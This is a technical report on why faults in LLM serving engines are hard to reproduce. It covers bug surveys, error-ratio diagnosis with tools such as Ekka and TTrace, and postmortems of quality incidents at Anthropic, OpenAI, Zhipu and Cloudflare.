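Developers of deterministic engines argue that engineers accept unexplained differences too easily. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "defeatism" to loosen the threshold of a failing test or to assume that a small difference in log-probabilities is not a real bug. Gond and colleagues write that determinism helps developers isolate bugs that appear only with particular batches, and *DeepSeek-V4* recommends deterministic training for debugging hardware and software.

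Small rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another calculates their probabilities to update the model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed when the two programs rounded differently and ran smoothly when their results were identical. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

The case for a tolerance is strongest when the two systems differ. *CoRun* guarantees identical output only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs, and Vosti and Detent have similar limits. Cankaya found that upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. After an upgrade like the first, a test with zero tolerance could flag almost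 every request.

Exact comparison is of limited use in tests against a reference implementation, where engineers need it most. The reference usually runs different kernels, often on different hardware, so it will round differently from the engine being tested even if both are correct.

Some researchers are trying to make exact comparison work across different machines. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes RepDL, a library that fixes rounding and the order of operations so that different machines give identical results. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates GPU arithmetic on a CPU, and it matched all 71 million values checked in one attention block. Both approaches require control over every rounding step, which customers of a hosted service do not have. For most comparisons between different systems, engineers still need a tolerance calibrated on correct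 runs of both.

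## Surveys of reported bugs and comparison with a reference

A deterministic engine gives the same output on every replay, so replay alone cannot distinguish a fault that is always present from the model's own behaviour. How much this matters depends on what share of real faults are always present. Nobody has measured this share directly, but several teams have sorted public bug reports for popular serving engines by symptom and cause.

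### What wrong output looks like in bug reports

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied vLLM, llama.cpp, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They collected 2,488 closed GitHub reports labelled as bugs, up to 1 December 2024. They drew a random sample of 958 and dropped 29 that did not describe an engine bug or gave too little information, which left 929.

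Two researchers developed the categories together from half of the reports, then classified the other half separately. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for causes.

Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms. Only 102 of the 929 bugs (11%) produced wrong text, and Liu and colleagues sorted these by what made the text look wrong.

| Sign | What users saw | Bugs | Share |
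|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | Large amounts of unreadable text | 37 | 36% |
| Incoherence | Readable but meaningless text | 20 | 20% |
| Inconsistency | Different output on another setup, with randomness switched off | 17 | 17% |
| Abnormal length | Very short answers, or answers that never stopped | 15 | 15% |
| Repetition | The same string over and over | 13 | 13% |

In 83% of these cases, the output looked wrong on its own. Only inconsistency requires comparison with a second output. In one case of inconsistency, vLLM's text differed from the original model's because of an error in the code that encodes each token's position.

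None of the signs in the table covers a fluent wrong answer, such as the total of 63 baby outfits. Such a report could count only as an inconsistency, and only if the user had a correct answer from another source. The survey probably undercounts the faults that are hardest to tell from ordinary model mistakes.

The signs work as automatic checks. Liu and colleagues ran llama.cpp with many generated combinations of settings and watched for crashes and the five signs. They found two bugs that the developers confirmed and fixed. One caused a crash and the other produced output of the wrong length.

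### Errors without an error message

*Ekka*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, covers only silent errors, in which the engine returns an answer normally but the answer is worse than it should be. The researchers searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", and checked the results by hand. They found 90 silent errors and studied the 70 whose reports were closed.

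The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with normal-looking text. Nonsense or endless repetition accounted for 24.7%, inconsistent output for 23.6%, and other problems, such as malformed JSON, for 7.9%. Liu and colleagues do not include lower accuracy among their five signs. Part of the difference must come from the search, since "accuracy" was one of the keywords.

| Root cause | Share |
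|---|---|
| Logic of the serving engine itself | 30.6% |
| Definition or settings of the model | 25.5% |
| GPU kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision, without a logic error | 19.4% |

These percentages cannot be shares of 70 reports, because 19.4% of 70 is 13.6. They match 30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98, so some reports probably had more than one cause.

Developers most often tracked down an error by switching settings on and off (74.3% of the 70 cases). They also built a minimal example (65.7%), compared the engine with another one (42.9%), searched older versions for the change that introduced the error (40.0%), and inspected the model's intermediate values (38.6%). The list does not include counting how often the error returned, perhaps because most of these errors returned every time.

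### Rounding errors that developers treat as bugs

The cases in the 19.4% make it harder to sort anomalies into faults and noise. In one of them, vLLM's results for e5-mistral-7b-instruct differed from those of the Transformers library because a running total in bfloat16 accumulated rounding errors.

Rounding can cause large errors even when a program's logic is correct. Bfloat16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but the next one it can represent is 258. If a program counts to 1,000 by adding 1 repeatedly and stores the total in bfloat16, it reaches 256, computes 257, rounds it back to 256, and stays there, 744 short of the correct total.

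Whether this is a fault depends on the specification. The program complies if the specification only requires a sum in bfloat16, but not if it requires output close to that of the original model. The developers in Gu and colleagues' sample evidently treated it as a fault, at least when users complained about the results.

Other surveys find far fewer numerical bugs. Liu and colleagues list 17 cases, one of which is unrelated to rounding (DeepSpeed treated microseconds as seconds). *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 313 bug fixes from 2024, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM, and attributes only one to numerical problems. Both studies include crashes and other obvious failures, so the 19.4% applies only to silent quality problems that users reported, and the share among all engine bugs is much lower.

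Because this rounding repeats, a two-thirds vote would confirm the running-total error, while a clean replay on the same engine would probably lead engineers to dismiss it. It is more useful to check whether the error is larger than the number format makes unavoidable. For that, engineers need a more precise result for comparison, such as the full FP32 run that Zhu and colleagues used as their reference.

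### A fault that repeats on every run

Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, exposed a bug in vLLM that repeated replay on vLLM would not have revealed. Some of Gemma 3's layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the rest use full attention. Raschka explains in a guide to model designs that the full-attention layers still let information travel across the whole text.

vLLM wrongly applied the window in every layer. According to Gu and colleagues, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell by nearly 30%. The engine gave no warning, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. Later vLLM code checks each layer's type before it applies the window.

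In a published example, a customer orders two sandwiches at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. When run in Transformers, the model added $15, $3 and $2 to get $20 and reached the correct total of $29. In vLLM, it calculated the same three amounts, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 to get $45 and gave a total of $100. This looks like a mistake that a small model makes on its own.

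The window was wrong on every run, so both a clean replay and a deterministic mode would have repeated the error. A majority vote would have confirmed that the answer of $100 kept returning, but not whether the fault lay in the engine or the model. Running the same weights in Transformers settles that with one request.

A difference between the two texts does not show which part of the engine is wrong, because the numbers have passed through dozens of layers by then. To find the faulty part, engineers compare the two programs' activations after each component.

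### Why a fixed limit on the difference fails

Two correct programs produce slightly different activations, and the difference grows as the computation proceeds. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bfloat16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a 22-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. The distance between the two runs' activations grew from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 after the last layer. A limit of 0.1 would flag the later layers of a correct model, while a limit of 1 would accept an error 500 times the normal size at the start.

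*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in programs that train a model on many GPUs. It runs a trusted single-GPU version twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the size of one rounding error, and uses the change in each intermediate result to set a threshold for that result. It then compares the multi-GPU program with the trusted one after a single training step. The method detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and three new ones. With one of the known bugs, developers who watched only the training loss (the model's average error) would have waited 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to see a 3% discrepancy.

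### The error ratio

Ekka, the system that Gu and colleagues built for serving engines, adapts this idea. It runs the reference implementation twice, once in the usual low precision and once in full precision, and uses the distance between the two runs as the unit of measurement. For each component, the error ratio is

*R* = ‖*S* − *F*‖ / ‖*L* − *F*‖,

where *S* is the list of values from the suspect engine in low precision, *L* the list from the reference in low precision, and *F* the list from the reference in full precision. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

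Suppose a component produces two numbers, and their full-precision values are 1.000 and 2.000. The low-precision reference gives 1.003 and 2.004, which rounding has moved a distance of √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005 from the full-precision result. The suspect engine gives 1.030 and 1.960, a distance of √(0.030² + 0.040²) = 0.05. *R* is therefore 10, so the suspect engine's output is ten times as far from the full-precision result as the reference's.

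If the suspect engine is sound, its rounding errors differ from the reference's but are about the same size, so *R* should be close to 1. *R* can fall below 1 if the suspect's rounding errors happen to be smaller.

Before computing *R*, Ekka has to match components that the two programs organise differently. For example, vLLM combines three matrix multiplications that Transformers carries out separately. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, pairs up the components and writes code that rearranges one program's output to fit the other's. Ekka then looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high.

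These distances are invented:

| Component, in order of execution | Reference to full precision | Suspect to full precision | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Layer 3, normalisation | 0.030 | 0.270 | 9.0 |
| Layer 3, matrix multiplication | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1.05 |
| Layer 6, attention | 0.050 | 0.600 | 12.0 |
| Layer 6, matrix multiplication | 0.060 | 0.660 | 11.0 |
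| Last layer | 0.800 | 6.400 | 8.0 |

The ratio of 9.0 in layer 3 disappears at the next component. A real error there would have affected everything that followed, so it is more likely that the rearranging code compared the wrong numbers. The ratio stays high from the attention in layer 6 onwards, so that component is the most likely source of the bug.

A fixed limit on the raw distance would have passed everything in layer 6 and first flagged a later component that works correctly, because the limit would have to be above 0.8 to accept the reference's own rounding in the last layer.

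### How well the ratio separates faults from rounding

Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. To check this limit, Gu and colleagues measured components of three models that ran correctly, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in bfloat16 and FP8. The median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, depending on the model and engine, and the 99th percentile was at most 1.41. In nine reproduced bugs, the faulty component's ratio was never below 3.13. Six of the nine were:

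| Engine and model | Fault | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, Gemma 3 | Wrong size for the sliding window | 3.13 |
| vLLM, ERNIE 4.5 | Wrong number format in one component | 9.47 |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 | Sliding window in every layer | 17.00 |
| vLLM, Llama 4 | Mismatched dimensions in normalisation | 17.49 |
| SGLang, Llama 4 | Incomplete support for an attention method | 410.96 |
| vLLM, Qwen 3 Reranker | Final layer split wrongly between GPUs | 1,093.75 |

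The ERNIE case shows that the ratio can reveal a precision error when the reference does not share it. If the reference used the same poor number format, its low-precision run would differ just as much from the full-precision run, and *R* would stay near 1.

The gap between 1.41 and 3.13 is wide, but it comes from three sound models and nine bugs serious enough for users to notice. A subtler bug could have a ratio inside that gap. None of the three models is a mixture of experts. Rounding can change the routing in such a model, so its sound components may well have more high ratios.

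In the full test, Ekka tried to diagnose 17 real bugs. Each attempt could name three suspect components, and the first attempt included the faulty one 80% of the time, 28 and 34 percentage points above the rates of two general-purpose coding agents. With five attempts per bug, Ekka succeeded at least once for 15 of the 17 bugs (88%). A diagnosis cost about $30 on average.

The researchers gave Ekka prompts that triggered a known problem, so the 80% measures how well it locates a fault after someone has established that it exists. They did not run the whole procedure on sound engines to see how often it would still report a suspected fault.

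Ekka also diagnosed four errors whose reports were still open, and the developers confirmed all four:

- vLLM left out the token that marks the beginning of a text for Gemma 3, which lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems.
- vLLM gave wrong output for the speech model whisper-large-v3 because of how it recorded GPU operations for later reuse.
- SGLang's output for Qwen 2 differed from the reference because of a FlashInfer kernel.
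- SGLang produced images with garbled lettering for Qwen Image because of a wrong normalisation formula.

Users had already noticed the symptoms of these errors, which the paper calls new, but the causes were unknown. The Qwen 2 error is also one of the 17 test bugs.

### What a reference cannot settle

Gu and colleagues state that Ekka is less suitable for concurrency bugs, hardware corruption and slowdowns, because these leave no stable difference to trace. If two overlapping requests corrupt each other's cached data once in 50 runs, the run that Ekka records will probably not show the fault. GRIEF searches for faults of this kind, so the two tools complement each other. Ekka also concentrates on the model's definition and the kernels, which leaves out errors in the serving engine's logic, the largest group in its own survey. *torchtest2* (2026), a set of automatic checks for neural networks,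 has a similar limit, because most of the bugs in two collections of real silent bugs were outside the model, where its checks do not apply.

The method also needs a correct reference. In 2026 a user reported a fault in Transformers, the library that usually serves as the reference (atbolsh, in *Bug Report*). When Transformers processes prompts of different lengths together, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. The user tried 13 amounts of padding on a prompt with an image for Gemma 4. Twelve moved the logits by at most about 0.7, which is ordinary rounding error. Padding of seven tokens moved them by up to 40, and the highest-scoring token became an audio marker.

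The user later found that the fault occurs whenever the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32. Two versions of the library gave results that were identical to the last bit, and Google staff reproduced the problem. The final text was still a fluent description of the picture, so atbolsh wrote that it "looks like sampling variance, not a broken forward".

An error like this can make a correct engine look faulty. If it affects the reference's low-precision and full-precision runs alike, those two runs stay close together while the correct engine is far from both, so the error ratio *R* is large. Running the reference on one unpadded prompt at a time would avoid this particular bug. More generally, a third implementation could show whether the engine or the reference is wrong.

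Conversely, the suspect engine and the reference can agree on wrong values when developers build the engine to match the reference. About 21% of vLLM's tests compare two implementations, often vLLM and Transformers, and *The Foundation Cracks* warns that vLLM may inherit errors from Transformers as a result. Transformers' own tests offer limited protection, since only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs in that study (6%) made a test fail when they were introduced. Among 139 of the bugs examined more closely, tests had run all the faulty lines in 26% of cases without detecting the wrong result.

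### What public issue trackers hide

These surveys include only bugs that were noticed, reported in public and resolved. Liu and colleagues left out closed-source engines, open reports and reports without informative comments. Gu and colleagues excluded the 20 open reports when they counted causes. Developers also fix some bugs that nobody has reported, which is one reason *The Foundation Cracks* started from code changes instead. The number of reports is a poor guide to harm, because a crash that thousands of people hit counts the same as a wrong answer that one person spotted.

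Because the surveys include only resolved reports, they undercount intermittent faults. If a developer tries a reported request three times and sets the report aside when nothing happens, a fault that occurs on every run always passes this filter, while one with a reproduction rate of 1% passes about 3% of the time. Even if users reported both kinds equally often, the surveys would then contain about 34 times as many of the first kind as of the second.

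Gu and colleagues selected further when they built their test set. They could use only 12 of the 36 errors in their survey that lay in the model or the kernels. Most of the others needed hardware they did not have or models too large for their machines, but four needed old software versions or very specific timing or text lengths.

The surveys attribute few bugs to concurrency. Liu and colleagues count 39 among 929, and *The Foundation Cracks* lists two among 313. Either such bugs are rare, or few reports of them last long enough to be counted. GRIEF's results favour the second explanation, since its short campaigns produced seven concurrency findings that the maintainers acknowledged.

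## Incidents in deployed services where faults were hard to reproduce

The bug surveys mostly miss closed services and intermittent faults. Some of the best evidence on both comes from reports that providers publish after users complain about falling quality.

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to report worse answers. According to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), these reports at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation, which found three separate faults.

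### A fault on some servers only

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software misrouted about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the software misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

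The routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. A user who asked again in the same conversation would therefore probably reach the same wrong server and see the problem return. An engineer who sent the same text as a new request had a 99.2% chance of reaching a sound server, and about a 92% chance of reaching only sound servers in ten new requests.

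The misrouting rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A Vertex customer who tried to reproduce a fault reported by a user of Anthropic's own service would almost certainly have failed.

Benchmarks were a poor way to detect the misrouting. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% could lower accuracy by at most 0.8 points, while sampling error is about two points on a test of 500 questions. Anthropic does not describe any replay that exposed the fault. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but its engineers did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change, which looked like standard maintenance. They corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached every platform by 18 September. Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously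 on its production systems, since a test on a separate, correctly configured server cannot detect misrouting.

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after releasing a new Codex model in mid-September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) is the Codex team's account of its investigation. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines. A statistical model relating users' hourly return rates to hardware, software version, time of day and other factors gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. The account gives no effect sizes and no cause, so the difference could be a fault, ordinary numerical noise or a chance result among many comparisons.

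A request can also reach a different model from the one the user chose. In February 2026, a Codex user turned on detailed logging after noticing that the agent had become slower and felt different. The user found the model listed in the log as GPT-5.2, according to their forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The discussion does not establish the cause. Someone who replayed that request on GPT-5.3-Codex would have been testing another model, and might have blamed rounding or sampling for the difference in output.

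### How the sampler lost the most likely token

Anthropic's hardest fault to diagnose was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude normally uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. This requires ranking the tokens by probability. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, a large model is spread over dozens of chips or more, which must exchange data to produce the ranking. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely ones, where mistakes should hardly matter.

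The fault developed in four steps:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced that problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA, the compiler that turns the program into TPU instructions, could carry out some of the operations in 32-bit precision. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then disagreed.
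3. They rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. The postmortem dates the release to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. With the workaround gone, users began to see the effects.

A precision mismatch can remove the most likely token, as this invented example shows. Suppose the token's probability is 0.8013, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.8008. One operation computes the maximum probability in 32-bit precision and gets 0.8013. Another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that maximum, so it removes the most likely token, whose 16-bit probability is only 0.8008.

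The effect on users depends on which tokens remain when the leading one is lost. If the customer-support agent from the earlier example loses `lookup_order`, it asks a clarifying question with a probability of 88% or denies the request with a probability of 12%. Refusals become five times as common, but each still looks like a rare draw. The fault is easier to spot where the model is almost certain. If the leading token has a probability of 99.9%, any replacement has a log-probability below −6.9 under a correctly working model. A reference check such as cross-entropy could therefore have detected the fault from the returned tokens, but Anthropic does not report running one.

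The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the top-k step, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain this, but a compiler bug would plausibly behave this way. An optimising compiler processes neighbouring operations together, so changing one can alter the machine instructions for another. A debugging tool that inspects intermediate values may also change the compiled program. Since batch size also varied with traffic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next with no change to the code.

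A small test program reproduced the bug in approximate top-k without the rest of the serving system, and Anthropic gave it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm. The same code returned correct results on a CPU, so a replay there would not have revealed the bug. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

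### A rollback without a reproduction

Anthropic first saw the top-k bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It then noticed that users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 matched the same bug, and rolled that model back on 12 September. Its engineers also rolled back the change on Sonnet 4, although they could not reproduce the bug there after extensive investigation.

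That decision was reasonable given the evidence they had. A series of clean replays puts an upper bound on how often a bug recurs only under the conditions tested, and this bug depended on batch sizes, model configurations and surrounding code. The same new sampling code had already failed on another model. Undoing the change also had little downside, while a remaining fault could have continued to damage answers.

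Nobody could tell from users' reports whether the top-k bug affected Sonnet 4, because misrouting and a separate corruption fault affected the model in the same weeks. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident record *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs, one of which had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests. But by 17 September, Anthropic described three bugs in its postmortem and only suspected that the top-k bug had affected Sonnet 4. The earlier entry may have combined the top-k bug with the corruption fault.

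### Stray characters with different causes

The corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic found the problem and undid the change on 2 September. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

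OpenAI found a similar symptom with a different cause. In one published example, Codex began explaining some code in English and finished in Korean. Tibo attributes this to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

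A log-probability check could miss both faults, for different reasons. On Anthropic's servers, the engine had calculated a high probability for the stray character, so the logged value would have looked normal. Only a clean replay could have shown that the character was unlikely. In the Codex case, the strange tokens came first, and the model may then have been quite likely to continue in Korean. The Korean words alone could therefore have passed the check, even if a sound engine had calculated their probabilities.

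Users of GLM-5 models from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, engineers could not reproduce the problem locally. They then simulated production conditions, raised the load and changed the balance between prefill and decode, which ran on separate servers. Under those conditions, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 produced faulty output.

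At that rate, an engineer needs about 6,000 to 10,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing the anomaly once. Even that many may not be enough on an idle server, because the fault depended on the timing of overlapping work. When a request ended early, the decode server could give that request's KV cache memory to another request while the prefill server was still writing old data to it. Zhipu made the decode server wait for confirmation that all writing had finished before reusing the memory. It also fixed a second timing fault, in which the engine could start reading cached data before the data finished loading.

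According to the summary, the memory fix lowered the anomaly rate from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Both figures are far below the 0.03 to 0.05% seen in the simulation. They may refer to ordinary traffic instead of the stress test, but the summary contains no explanation for the difference, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Zhipu also found a warning signal in speculative decoding, which saves time by having a fast program propose several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The main model accepted unusually few tokens when the text was garbled, which pointed to a mismatch in the KV cache, and unusually many when the text was repetitive. Zhipu set its servers to stop an answer if the acceptance rate rose above 0.96, or if the average accepted length was below 1.4 tokens once the answer had passed 128 tokens. This check works on live requests without replay, although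 a correct answer with a lot of repetition might also exceed the upper limit. The summary gives no false alarm rate.

Cloudflare, a company that runs open models in its data centres, checks the cache more directly. Its *Smaller, faster, safer* describes giving each page of cache memory a tag that changes whenever the server assigns the page to a new use. The server records the tags that each request expects and compares them with the actual tags before it reads the cache. If the tags do not match, it aborts the request. In tests at four levels of load, the check lowered throughput by 0.38% to 0.79%.

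Cloudflare introduced the check because even a one-in-a-billion error would occur regularly at its volume of requests, and no practical number of replays would reproduce such an error. The check can catch a request that points to the wrong page, but not incorrect data on the right page. Cloudflare does not report how many requests it has aborted.

### Faults outside the engine

Engineers can test a serving engine thoroughly and still miss a fault in the software around it. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product.

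| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty clearing of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its employees' use.

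Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning level to shorten waiting times, and reversed the change after users objected. The clearing of earlier reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block.

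Suppose a programmer works with Claude Code for ten turns, takes a 70-minute break and then continues. By turn 15, the model should still have its reasoning from turns 11 to 14, but the program has removed all but the latest part of it. Users noticed that the model forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the stored prompts, so the servers had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

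The serving engine was working correctly. If an engineer had replayed one of the shortened requests alone, the output would have been as likely as it was originally, because the reasoning was missing from the replay too. Neither GRIEF's log-probability check nor a comparison with a reference implementation would have detected a fault. To reproduce the bug, an engineer had to replay the whole session, including the idle hour, in the affected version of Claude Code. Comparing the text that the program sent with the history it should have sent would have revealed the fault without any statistics.

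Two unrelated experiments made even a full replay difficult. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers missed it even when they used the public version of the program. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, they used two models to review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

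The instruction to write shorter text limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not give the number of questions or evaluations, so readers cannot calculate how easily such a drop could occur by chance. Chance is less likely because both models showed the drop, but both may have had trouble with the same few questions.

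OpenAI's Codex investigation missed a fault that was hard to reproduce. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security measure first released on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0 of the Codex program. Commands launched by the agent could receive environment variables (settings that one program passes to another) that differed from those in the user's own shell. Some tools then switched to another way of working without showing an error message. According to Fitch, the problem appeared only in release builds and with certain arrangements of these settings.

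OpenAI had evaluated every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the affected ones, and had moved its staff to the same setup as customers. Its test machines probably lacked the settings that triggered the fault. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, with a reproduction and benchmarks, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings.

### What to record for a replay

These cases suggest what an operator needs to save when it processes a request, because much of it is impossible to recover afterwards.

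| Record | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Exact input tokens, including instructions and earlier turns | Claude Code's missing reasoning |
| Times of events in the session, including pauses | The idle hour in Claude Code |
| Server group and name of the model that answered | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests |
| Type of chip and the individual machine | The top-k bug on TPUs |
| Versions of the client, engine and compiler, with active experiments | Claude Code's display experiment |
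| Batch size, overlapping requests and cache events | GLM-5's memory conflict |
| Seed, temperature and limits on the allowed tokens | Codex's constrained sampling bug |
| Output tokens and their log-probabilities | Anthropic's output corruption |

The input has to be the tokens that reached the engine, not just the text the user typed. When OpenAI compared the tokens its interface had sent to the engine over several months, it found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools. Its engineers concluded that the newlines did not affect performance, but without the tokens they might not have known that the input had changed.

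Stored log-probabilities can also help locate a fault. If the original engine gave a token a log-probability of −0.1 and a clean replay gives it −12, the original calculation was probably wrong, as on the misconfigured TPUs. If both runs give −12, the calculation is consistent, and the token came from a very rare draw or a fault in the sampler. At temperature zero, the sampler should always pick the most likely token, so a single record can be enough to identify a sampler fault. The record shows one if another token had a clearly higher log-probability than the token returned. This check requires the engine to store the log-probabilities before the sampler removes any candidates.

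Storing everything is expensive. Five candidates per position, at eight bytes each for the token number and log-probability, take 40 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer, or four terabytes a day for 100 million such answers. The prompts also contain private information. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the 2025 faults harder to reproduce.

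As a compromise, an operator could keep routing, hardware, version and timing metadata for every request, but keep the full text only when a user reports a problem and agrees to share it. The metadata would have been enough to count misrouted requests. For requests whose text is not kept, the operator could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the input tokens, which can confirm that a replay used the same input without directly revealing the text.

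### What company accounts cannot show

None of these accounts gives the total number of complaints or the share that the confirmed faults explain. Users can also complain because their tasks get harder, their conversations get longer or they have a run of unlucky samples. OpenAI, for instance, found that Codex performed worse after it had repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room, and that more sessions were using this feature. Without a count of complaints by cause, readers cannot tell how likely it is that a new complaint about quality reflects a fault.

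Like the bug surveys, these accounts mainly cover problems that someone managed to diagnose. Fitch's bug shows that even a detailed investigation can miss something, so OpenAI's statement that it found no single large cause applies only to the conditions OpenAI tested.

Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind the published percentages. OpenAI does not explain how it counted the sessions affected by constrained sampling, and Anthropic does not publish the measurements that show how much worse misrouted answers were. Readers also cannot use the postmortem to verify Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, since its explanation of the bugs does not rule out other, undisclosed changes.

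Independent monitoring can fill only part of this gap. B3IT, which monitors near-tied answers for changes, collects 15 short answers per check. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a check has only an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted answer, and one unusual answer among 15 would rarely raise an alarm.
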